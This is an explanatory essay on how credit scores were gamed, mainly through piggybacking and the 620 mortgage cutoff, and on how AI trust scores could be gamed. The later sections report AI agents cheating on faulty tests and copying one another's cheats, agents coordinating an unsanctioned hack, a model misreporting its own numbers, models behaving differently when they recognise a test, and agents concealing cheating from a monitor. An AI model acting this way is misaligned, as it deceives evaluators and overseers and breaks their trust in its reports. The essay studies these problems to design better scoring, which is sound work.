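The FTC used the act in 2020 against BoostMyScore, a Colorado company that sold places on strangers' credit cards for $325 to $4,000. The company had promised to raise customers' credit scores by 100 to 120 points within two to six weeks. The settlement barred it from selling access to other people's accounts. The defendants couldn't pay the $6.6 million judgment and owed only about $65,000. The company had told customers that the practice was legal, but the FTC replied that it "has never determined that credit piggybacking is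 legal", as quoted by the law firm Orrick (2020).

The FTC also alleged that the company's service raised scores much less than promised. FICO says that in an earlier case, one of its scientists used simulations to help the FTC rebut another firm's claim that piggybacking would always lift scores into the 700s. FICO had an interest in showing that its score was hard to manipulate, but the Federal Reserve economists' results for people with recent late payments support the same conclusion. Many customers may therefore have paid for services that barely raised their scores.

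Suing one seller did not remove the supply of accounts for rent. *FTC Shuts Down Credit Repair Using Tradelines, Piggybacking, and Identity Theft Reports* quotes a later FTC complaint against a different firm. In December 2019, that firm had bought BoostMyScore's list of 220 cardholders willing to rent out places on a total of 524 accounts. The complaint says the buyers already knew the FTC was investigating BoostMyScore.

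Fraudsters can use the same cardholders to build credit histories for people who don't exist. They typically combine a real Social Security number with a made-up name and date of birth. Building a credit history honestly would take years, but Microblink explains that the fraudster can shorten the wait by buying authorised-user status on old accounts. Once the invented person has a good score, the fraudster borrows as much as possible and disappears.

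This does much more damage per case than ordinary piggybacking. If 10 invented people join the 1,000 ordinary borrowers at 620 and all of them default, the group's default rate rises from 1.6% to 2.6%, a bigger increase than 50 real borrowers with rented accounts would cause. A credit score is also not suited to catching invented people, because it estimates how a person with a given history will behave, not whether that person exists. A lender has to check the applicant's identity separately.

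### Credit limits that lenders withheld

Lenders could distort scores too. They report to the bureaus voluntarily, and some card issuers left out their customers' credit limits. To calculate how much of the limit a customer is using, a scorer then needs a substitute for it, such as the customer's highest balance to date.

A woman who owes $2,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit is using 20% of her limit. If the issuer withholds the limit and she has never owed more than $2,500, she appears to be using 80%. On the simple scorecard described earlier, she would lose the 17 points for keeping her balance below half the limit, which would lower a score of 620 to 603. Her implied default rate would rise from 1.6% to 2.9%, although she had done nothing differently.

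Leaving out credit limits helped the issuer because its rivals used bureau data to choose whom to send card offers, and a good customer with a lower score would get fewer of them. Some limits were missing only because the card had no fixed limit.

People who use more of their card limits tend to have much lower credit scores. In the Federal Reserve sample, people who used less than a quarter of their limits had an average score of 72 on the percentile scale, compared with 27 for those who used at least three-quarters. The ratio doesn't account for the whole gap, because the heavy users were also late with payments far more often. Still, a false ratio could change someone's score substantially. Piggybacking made bad risks look good and withholding limits from credit reports made good risks look bad, so both made scores less accurate at ranking borrowers by giving the same score to people with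 different risks.

### The 620 cutoff

The best-known evidence that reliance on credit scores made them less accurate comes from the mortgage boom, and it concerns lenders more than borrowers. After Freddie Mac's 1995 letter, lenders came to look more closely at applicants with FICO scores below 620. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) asked whether this cutoff had led lenders to screen applicants just above it less carefully.

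Suppose one borrower has a credit score of 619 and another has 621. The second should be a very slightly better risk. A lender can learn more about both by asking, for instance, how secure their jobs are. Economists call this "soft" information because it is hard to write into a contract, while the score and the loan size are "hard" information. Investors who buy pools of mortgages see only the hard information. If they buy loans more readily at scores of 620 and above, the lender expects to sell the second borrower's loan and has less reason to gather soft information. The lender is more likely to be stuck with the first borrower's loan, so it checks that borrower more carefully.

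The study used more than a million subprime home loans that lenders made between 2001 and 2006 and then sold to investors. It focused on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers did not have to prove their income. There were about twice as many of these just above a score of 620 as just below, although the number of Americans with each score changes smoothly across that range. Loans just above 620 defaulted about 10–25% more often than those just below, which added half to one percentage point to an average default rate of around 5%. Interest rates, down payments and the incomes of borrowers' neighbourhoods were nearly the same on both sides.

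Keys and colleagues compared these with full-documentation loans. The important cutoff for those was a score of 600, and again there were about twice as many loans just above it as just below. But the default rates on the two sides did not differ significantly. This fits their explanation, because a lender that has already seen proof of income and savings has less left to discover about the borrower.

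Borrowers might have caused the pattern by pushing their own scores over the line. To rule this out, Keys and colleagues looked at Georgia and New Jersey, which passed strict laws against abusive lending in 2002 and 2003 respectively. The laws exposed investors to lawsuits over the loans they bought, and sales of subprime loans from those states fell sharply. The jumps at 620 shrank, then returned quickly after both states relaxed their laws. Fair Isaac says a borrower needs three to six months to improve a score, so changes in lenders' behaviour are a better explanation.

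Keys and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their study that the score "loses its predictability around the threshold". Unlike in piggybacking, nobody's score was false. The borrower at 621 really had a slightly better record than the one at 619. But the lender's extra checks had removed some of the bad risks below the threshold and not above it.

### A rival explanation

Bubb and Kaufman (2009), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders checked borrowers with scores below 620 more carefully, but deny that the sale of loans was the reason. They argue that a lender that kept every loan would also use a cutoff, because a check such as an interview is all-or-nothing and has a fixed cost.

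In their model, an extra check costs c for each dollar lent and catches a share s of the people who would default. If an applicant's chance of default is d, the check saves d × s on average, so it pays for itself when

d × s > c, or d > c ÷ s.

If a check costs $2 per $100 lent and catches a quarter of future defaulters, the lender should check everyone whose chance of default is above 8%. Just on the safe side of that line, it lends to everyone and about 8% default. Just on the other side, it turns away a quarter of the future defaulters, and the default rate among the remaining borrowers is

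(0.08 × 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.08 × 0.25) ≈ 6.1%.

The borrowers with slightly worse scores default less, even though the lender hasn't sold a single loan.

The two explanations make different predictions about how many loans lenders sell. If investors' preferences cause the cutoff, lenders should sell a larger share of the loans they make just above 620. Keys and colleagues couldn't measure this because their data contained only loans that lenders had sold. Bubb and Kaufman used records covering nearly 60% of active American mortgages, including those that lenders kept. They studied loans made between 2003 and 2007:

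| Type of loan | Rise in default rate at 620 (percentage points) | Change in share sold at 620 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy | 2.1 | +0.4 |
| Too large for them to buy ("jumbo") | 2.8 (not statistically significant) | +4.7 |
| Low-documentation | 5.9 | −1.4 |

Among low-documentation loans, the group that mattered most to Keys and colleagues, defaults jumped at the 620 cutoff but the share of loans sold did not rise. The cutoff was also sharper among the lenders that sold the fewest loans. Bubb and Kaufman trace it to guidance from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which told lenders to look more closely at applications below 620 but did not refuse to buy those loans. The two companies' software also tended to send these applications to a human underwriter. The new laws in Georgia and New Jersey changed how easily lenders could sell loans,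 but they also restricted lending practices directly.

Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had wrongly combined loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) then analyzed them separately. They found jumps in defaults without matching jumps in sales among loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, among jumbo loans, and among loans from 2008 and 2009, when the private market had collapsed. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, added loans that banks had kept and still found that selling affected lenders' checks on low-documentation subprime borrowers. Their evidence included how long loans took to sell as well as the share sold. Time to sale matters because a lender that holds a loan longer is more exposed if the borrower soon stops paying.

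Bubb and Kaufman better explain why the cutoff appears among lenders that kept their loans and after private investors had left. Keys and colleagues better explain why the jump in defaults faded when loans became harder to sell and returned when selling became easier, though Bubb and Kaufman raise a serious objection to that test. The safest reading is that fixed costs and official guidance created the cutoff, and that easy sales may have made it worse for subprime borrowers who did not prove their income.

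Neither explanation easily accounts for the size of the drop in lending below 620. In Bubb and Kaufman's main sample, there were about 36% fewer loans just below 620 than just above, but only about 14% of borrowers near that score defaulted within 18 months. If the extra checks had removed only those defaulters, lending would have fallen by at most about 14%. Lenders must also have turned away or discouraged many people who would have repaid.

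### Why older models underpredicted defaults

The studies of the 620 cutoff compare borrowers whose scores differ by a few points. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Seru, Rajan and Vig (2015) examine the whole subprime market from 1997 to 2006, as lenders sold a growing share of their loans. They argue that the meaning of a credit score depends partly on what else lenders check.

In a hypothetical example, 100 applicants all score 640 and don't prove their income, and ten of them would default if they got loans. In 1998, a loan officer calls their employers and turns away six of those ten. The lender makes 94 loans, and four default. An analyst who fits a model to these loans concludes that a score of 640 means a 4.3% risk of default. By 2005, the lender sells all its loans and has stopped calling employers. It makes 100 loans to the same kinds of people, and ten default. The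 scores describe the applicants' records as accurately as before, but the model predicts fewer than half of the defaults.

Seru and colleagues say that selling loans gave lenders a reason to favour those that looked good on the facts they reported to investors, even when unreported facts were worrying. They found that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as lenders sold more loans. This makes sense if lenders stopped charging more when they heard something worrying, and instead charged everyone with the same score the same rate. They also fitted a default model to loans from when lenders sold fewer of them and applied it to later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and the errors were concentrated among borrowers for whom the unreported facts mattered most.

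That pattern is the strongest part of their case. House prices also fell, which raises defaults however carefully lenders choose borrowers, because an owner in trouble can no longer sell the house for enough to repay the loan. A model fitted to years of rising prices would have predicted too few defaults even if every loan officer had kept telephoning. But falling prices alone wouldn't obviously cause the largest errors among the borrowers whom lenders had most reason to question.

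Average credit scores did not predict the rise in defaults on low-documentation loans. In the data Keys and colleagues used, the average FICO score of low-documentation borrowers rose from 630 in 2001 to 655 in 2006. Of the loans made to these borrowers in 2005, 7.8% were in default 10 to 15 months after they began, compared with 15.5% of those made in 2006.

### How much accuracy was lost?

Most of the loss of accuracy was in calibration. In the FICO figures cited earlier, the score that corresponded to a 2% default rate rose by 50 to 60 points in about two years. Gaming by borrowers can't explain much of this, although Inman reported in 2007 that critics partly blamed easily manipulated scores for the rise in subprime defaults. The companies that rented out accounts only began to appear that year, after lenders had made most of the loans that were defaulting. The recession, falling house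 prices and careless lending are much better explanations.

Scores became less accurate at ranking some groups of borrowers. Rented accounts could badly distort the scores of people with short credit histories, and missing credit limits could do the same for careful card users. Among low-documentation borrowers, those just above 620 were briefly worse risks than those just below it. On the invented scale, where every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, a default rate 10–25% higher equals a drop of only about three to six points. A borrower at 625 might therefore have been a worse risk than one at 619, but one at 680 was still a much better risk than either.

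Scores kept their general ability to rank borrowers by risk partly because careless lending and falling house prices raised defaults across a wide range of scores, leaving most borrowers in the same order. Scores were also hard for borrowers to fake on a large scale, because they depend mostly on payment history and debt, which lenders report, not borrowers. Without fraud or a rented account, a borrower usually has to pay on time for several years to build a record of doing so, and people who do that are better risks.

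## How would scores for AI systems be gamed?

Borrowers could rarely fake a credit score because lenders supplied most of the records behind it. An AI trust score usually comes from tests, and a developer can often tune its system for a test and choose which version to submit. The system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Any of these can raise the score without improving the honesty or reliability it is meant to measure.

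### Training on the test

If test questions get into a model's training data, the model can repeat answers it has already seen. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident because many tests are on the internet. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a test's questions without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. Its expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%. A scorer can detect this by keeping some questions private, as MASK does, because the model will score only about 70% on those.

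Keeping test questions private does less to prevent gaming if the developer trains on similar material. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data from Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They gave copies of a model the same amount of extra training but varied how much of the data came from Arena. On ArenaHard, a separate test made of similar questions, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The model improved little on other tasks.

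Arena, which runs the site, objected that the experiment can't show how much a model would gain with human voters, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. That criticism is fair, but MASK also uses fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may be a better guide to AI trust scores than to Arena's own leaderboard.

### The best of 27 versions

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena let developers test several versions of a model privately and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic labs had none.

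This would raise scores even if all 27 versions were equally good. Each score includes some luck, because a different set of voters would have given a slightly different result. If the luck follows a normal distribution, the best of n scores is on average about z standard deviations too high, where z is the point below which this share of the distribution lies:

(n − 0.375) ÷ (n + 0.25)

For 27 versions, the share is 26.625 ÷ 27.25 = 0.977, and z is about 2.0. A developer that publishes the best score from 27 equally good versions can therefore expect it to be too high by about two standard deviations of the measurement noise. The error grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 0.6 standard deviations for two versions to 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred.

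To show this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can pick its best score still benefits from the noise.

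Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how much testing multiple versions raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions' scores vary, which the researchers chose themselves. In Arena's own analysis, testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes come in.

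The margins of error suggest that these positions are closer than they look. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of 27 such scores would be about 22 points too high. Four times as many votes would halve that error, so an error of 11 points is plausible for a model with thousands of votes, and 22 for one with fewer. Either could move a model up several places in a close race.

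Arena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. New votes dilute the luck in the old ones, so if half the votes behind a score date from after the developer chose its version, about half of the error remains. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, complained that Arena's first response skipped the main point, that developers could hide their unsuccessful attempts. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard.

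Repeated attempts can distort a pass/fail certificate even more. Suppose a certificate requires 100 test cases without a failure. A product that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). If its developer can make 27 independent attempts and report only the best, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 73% (1 − 0.952²⁷).

### Looking worse on purpose

A developer may also want a worse score. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable their models may become, based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but described three drawbacks.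 According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), one drawback is that a company could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. Perplexity, another way to express the loss, depends on the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise. A less drastic trick would be to make a model give half of its probability to a meaningless symbol, which the company's software then discards. The model's perplexity would double, but users would get the same answers.

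Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they expect auditors to notice crude tricks and improve the rule. They are less sure about changes that could have an innocent explanation, such as a new training objective. Missing credit limits were similarly ambiguous because some card issuers withheld them on purpose and others had none to report.

### Systems that recognise a test

A test can mislead even if the developer doesn't cheat, because many models can detect that they are being tested. Researchers measure this in different ways. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts. The 43% cited earlier for Claude Mythos 5.2 came from examining the model's internal workings for signs that recognising a test had influenced a choice. As cheema notes, the same measure was 32–36% for three earlier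 Claude models, but Anthropic hasn't reported how much Mythos 5.2's behaviour changed or in which direction.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. But rankings of this ability depend on how it is measured. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asks which is which. It found that the order of the models can depend on which model wrote the real transcripts, and that a question that works well with one model can get answers little better than chance from another.

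A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

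peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a clear change in the other direction. The experiment put Anthropic's models in a situation where they could easily cheat. With one added sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a single test environment, and peralice calls the work tentative, but the drop is too large to be chance. In some other runs, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its own code, which at first made the grader look wrong for marking it as a cheat.

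The effect on an honesty score depends on how often the model recognises the test. If r is the share of test cases it recognises, then

measured lie rate = r × (lie rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (lie rate when it does not).

Suppose a model lies in 2% of the cases it recognises as tests and 10% of all others. If it recognises half of the test cases, its measured lie rate is 6%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 2.8%, although both versions lie 10% of the time in real use. A buyer would think the model had become much more honest, when it had only become better at recognising tests.

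The scorer couldn't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the gap between tests and real use varies by model. Hsu and Arnesen's results show that the gap can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

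A test of one agent can also miss how it behaves among others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a case in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code expected a wrong answer. The agent could be honest, by submitting correct code that failed this test or by stopping to report the fault, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that produced the wrong answer.

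When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of every submission and whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to a sentence telling the teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

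Further experiments gave three models records with different numbers of accepted cheats:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

A score based on the first column would rank gpt-4.1 as the most trustworthy of the three, but after a single accepted cheat it was much worse than gpt-5.6-terra. Being around other agents changed the ranking as well as the cheating rate, so recalibrating the score would not fully fix it.

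Catching cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a rejected cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

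Some results were more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had cheated once often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rules on their second problem. Every task in the study was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. They are still good evidence that a scorer should also test agents in groups.

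### When a published rule leads to improvement

Strategic classification is the study of how people respond when they know the rule used to judge them. In the simplest model, a rated party does whatever raises its score most for the money. Publishing the rule therefore leads to real improvement if that is the cheapest way to gain points, and to gaming if a trick is cheaper.

The scorer can influence this choice by deciding what to measure. Suppose a developer has $10,000 to spend, and the scorer can use a published test, a sample of the system's live work, or both:

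| How the developer spends $10,000 | Test result | Live result | Score from test alone | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the system | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Trains it on test-like questions | +3 | 0 | +3 | +1.5 |
| Gives it only easy tasks during the live sample | 0 | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |

The developer will train the system on test-like questions if only the test counts, but will fix the system if both results count equally. Each trick still works as well as before, but it raises only one measure, while fixing the system raises both. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds also leads the developer to fix the system. But if each trick added more than four points to its own measure, no weighting would make fixing the system the best choice, and the scorer would have to make the tricks harder or more expensive.

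Credit scores mostly encourage real improvement, because the usual way to gain points is to pay on time. The main exception was paying to be added as an authorized user on a stranger's credit card.

AI developers have more ways to game a score than borrowers do. A borrower can't start over, and adds only one payment a month to each account. A developer can test a system, adjust it and test it again, with as many versions as it can afford. Peralice tested only one change in wording because of the expense, but testing costs little compared with losing a major customer. The developer can also retrain the system using the score as a target. Training will then favour whatever raises the score, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the test that nobody has noticed.

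Retraining also makes genuine improvement easier. A developer can fix a fault once and give every customer the fix, whereas each borrower has to change their own habits. A test that closely resembles real work could therefore improve AI systems faster than credit scores improved borrowers.

### Remedies and their costs

Secret tests prevent developers from memorising the questions, but they are hard to keep secret. When a scorer tests a model over the internet, the questions go to the developer's computers. Singh and colleagues report that developers who run their own models receive every question Arena's users send them. The researchers raised the share of the site's questions they collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three versions instead of one. A scorer could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but many developers would refuse to hand over their most valuable asset.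 Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest developer to learn what to fix, and for outsiders to find errors in the test.

A scorer that keeps changing its test gives developers less time to prepare for it. But scores from different years become harder to compare, and new questions of the same kind offer little protection against a developer that trains on that kind of question. New questions work better against private retries, because if the developer has to choose a version before the scorer grades it on new questions, luck in earlier rounds doesn't affect the score. Singh and colleagues propose limiting each developer to three private versions and publishing every result. The highest score among three equally good versions would still be about 0.85 standard deviations too high, but buyers could see the other two scores and allow for this.

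None of these measures stops a model from recognising a test, so a scorer also needs to check real work. If a system fails 1% of its test cases, a scorer that reviews 1,000 randomly chosen live tasks should find 10 failures, give or take 3. Finding 30 would be strong evidence that the test understated the failure rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) already lists deployment simulations and monitoring of internal use alongside fixed tests, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use.

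An outside scorer would find it harder to assess live work, since the work contains customers' confidential data and somebody has to judge whether each task went well. Failures also harm customers until the scorer notices the problem. If the developer can tell which tasks the scorer will review, it can handle them differently, so the scorer has to choose tasks at random after they are done.

Auditors could also inspect a developer's training data and methods, as Larsen and colleagues suggest for limits on perplexity. This could uncover deliberate contamination that no test would reveal, but it requires rare skills and access to trade secrets. A developer that trains a model to satisfy its monitors may also teach it to hide bad behaviour. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised agents when a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. When this training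 was strong, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed their intention.

Penalties after a failure can make gaming unprofitable even if the scorer seldom catches it. If real improvement costs C, gaming costs c, and the scorer catches gaming with probability d, the penalty has to be larger than

(C − c) ÷ d.

If improving a system costs $500,000, gaming its score costs $20,000 and the scorer catches one case in ten, the penalty must exceed $4.8 million to deter gaming. A large developer could pay that, but a startup might go bankrupt before paying it in full. BoostMyScore's owners, for example, had to pay only about 1% of the judgment against them.

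A penalty also needs to distinguish gaming from bad luck. A system that fails in 0.1% of tasks will fail about 1,000 times in a million, even if its developer was honest about the risk. Fining the developer for each failure would discourage honest companies from seeking a score and give them a reason to hide failures. It would be fairer to penalise a developer whose system fails in use far more often than its score implied, but this requires a reliable count of both failures and tasks.

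## Who pays for the score, and who checks the scorer?

Even a score that nobody games can mislead if the scorer's customers prefer a high grade to an accurate one. Lenders pay for consumer credit scores, companies that issue bonds pay for their own ratings, and AI developers pay for their own certificates.

### FICO raises its prices

FICO gains little by inflating a borrower's score, because the borrower neither buys the score nor chooses who produces it. The drawback has been the score's price. After Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae adopted the FICO score in 1995, lenders that wanted to sell them mortgages came to need the score at any price.

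In 2026 FICO charged $10 for each mortgage score, up from $4.95. Lenders could instead pay $4.95 plus a $33 fee on funded loans, according to *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing* (Ehsan, 2026). Bill Pulte directs the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He claims the price has risen 1,800% since 2020, which would put the 2020 price at about 53 cents. Pulte is campaigning against FICO, but the company's own accounts show the same trend. Between July and September 2026, its revenue from mortgage scores rose 72% while volumes fell by a high single-digit percentage. If volumes fell 8%, revenue per score rose about 87%. FICO also set aside $65 million that quarter for an antitrust settlement.

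Lenders kept buying the score because it is a small part of a bill they can't avoid. Three scores, one from each bureau, cost $30 for a single applicant. Bolivar (2026) writes in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* that brokers say a full set of reports and scores costs more than $200. The rest goes to the bureaus and the resellers that combine their reports. The Community Home Lenders of America, a trade group that wants more competition, estimates that credit checks for one completed mortgage, including repeat checks, cost about $50 in 2022 and $540 in 2026.

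FICO's 2027 prices are harder to compare because it is negotiating them with each customer. It has promised to keep the wholesale price at $10 for lenders in its "Preferred Program". In November a network of independent lenders asked for a delay of at least three months, saying its members still didn't know what they would pay. FICO replied that the request was based partly on misinformation and that resellers set the final price (Sexton, 2026, *Credit score cost battle intensifies as lenders ask FICO for more time*).

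### The bureaus' own score

FICO's main rival, VantageScore, belongs to the three credit bureaus, so FICO competes with the companies that supply its data. In March 2026 all three bureaus cut the price of VantageScore 4.0 for mortgages to about $1. American Banker's *TransUnion fires latest volley in credit-score price war* reports that TransUnion had been charging $4. *Equifax holds $1 VantageScore 4.0 price through 2027* (Nunes, 2026) reports that TransUnion has since promised to charge $0.99 through 2028, and Equifax $1 through 2027.

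A cheap score from a bureau doesn't guarantee a cheap credit check. Both FICO and VantageScore need the bureaus' reports, so a bureau can give up $9 on the score and recover it by charging more for the report. A lending executive said Experian had recently raised the price of its reports by about $3 per borrower. FICO and the bureaus blame each other for rising costs. National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul* (2026) points out that Pulte is promoting the bureaus' score while accusing the bureaus of overcharging.

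Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began to accept VantageScore 4.0 from a limited group of lenders in April 2026. On 4 September Pulte ordered them to accept it from every lender. The published figures for its share since then differ widely:

| What the figure counts | VantageScore's share | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| New business at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, July–September | About 6% at each | The two companies' financial filings |
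| Mortgages they turned into securities, May–August | Over 9% | VantageScore |
| Mortgages turned into securities, September | 5% | VantageScore |
| Mortgages turned into securities, October | Over 20% | VantageScore |
| Applications created in Fannie Mae's software, September | 37% | Fannie Mae |

The 6% in the filings is the best guide up to September. Kingsley (2026), in *FICO loses ‘meaningful’ market share to VantageScore in the third quarter*, describes it as the first such disclosure, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have less reason than either scorer to exaggerate it. VantageScore's figures show an unexplained dip in September before the jump to over 20% reported in Rodriguez (2026), *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*. The 37% counts applications that included a VantageScore, and many of these may have had a FICO score too. That would help explain why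 FICO's chief executive said in November that the company had seen no significant loss of volume.

Early adoption also depended on two very large lenders. *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that on 14 August, United Wholesale Mortgage and Rocket each used VantageScore for over 30% of the loans they sent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A few large customers were also important to Fair, Isaac when it persuaded the bureaus to sell its first general score.

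The older model, Classic FICO, remains in use. In 2023 FHFA planned to retire it by the end of 2025, but it later abandoned that date (Inman, *Rollout of new mortgage credit scoring models pushed back*, 2025). Its replacement, FICO 10T, also looks at how a borrower's balances change over time. The latest timetable, from 24 November 2026, gives FHFA's target dates for FICO 10T: a pilot in December 2027, a limited release in April 2028, and a general release in September 2028, when Classic FICO would retire (Baynes, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, 2026).

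### Choosing a score for each loan

When FHFA approved VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T in 2022, it planned to require both scores with every loan, the ABA Banking Journal reported at the time. Under FHFA Director Pulte, a lender can choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore for each loan. The bureaus give VantageScore free to lenders who buy a FICO score, so a lender can see both before choosing which to use.

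Supporters of lender choice expect it to lower prices. Requiring both scores would guarantee each scorer a sale and leave it no reason to charge less. VantageScore has promoted a study by Deep Future Analytics that estimated first-year savings from full adoption at up to $649 million, and a later version raised the estimate to more than $930 million. FICO objects that the earlier study made false assumptions about prices and left out investors and insurers, according to National Mortgage News' *FHFA VantageScore savings sized up, FICO expands in mortgage*. Both companies have a financial interest in the dispute. Bureau prices for VantageScore fell in 2026 and FICO has frozen its price for some customers, so competition has had some effect.

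The objection is that lenders will choose whichever score is higher. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge an upfront fee that depends partly on the borrower's score. Until October, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee, but now they use the same table for both scores, with no adjustment. A United Wholesale Mortgage executive described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, and said the difference saves them thousands of dollars. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) quotes a loan originator who says other borrowers, particularly those with long credit histories, score lower on VantageScore than on FICO.

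Choosing the higher score can make loans look safer even if both models are equally good. On the invented scale used earlier, a score of 620 implies a default rate of 1.6%. Suppose 1,000 borrowers all have that risk, but each model makes errors, scoring half the borrowers at 605 and half at 635. Every borrower who scores 605 on one model scores 635 on the other. Either model alone gives an average of 620. If the lender can choose the higher score for each borrower, all 1,000 loans have a score of 635, which implies a default rate of 1.0%. Fannie Mae would charge for about 10 defaults, but about 16 borrowers would default.

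The fee gives lenders a much stronger reason to switch than the price of the score does. Replacing three $10 scores with three $0.99 scores saves $27. Rocket says that borrowers who saved money with VantageScore saved an average of $1,600 at closing, about 60 times as much. If the higher score is more accurate, perhaps because it counts years of rent payments that Classic FICO ignored, these borrowers had been paying too much. If the higher score is wrong, Fannie Mae is taking the same risk for a smaller fee.

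Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could respond by raising the fee at every score, but this would penalise borrowers whose lenders hadn't shopped around. In *Credit Allocation Shifts as a Result of Lender Choice*, Rossi (2026) analysed 200,000 loans and found that higher fees could push borrowers with scores of 660 to 740 towards government-insured loans and those above 760 towards private investors. Two researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also projected that the new scores would raise costs, but VantageScore disputes their projection.

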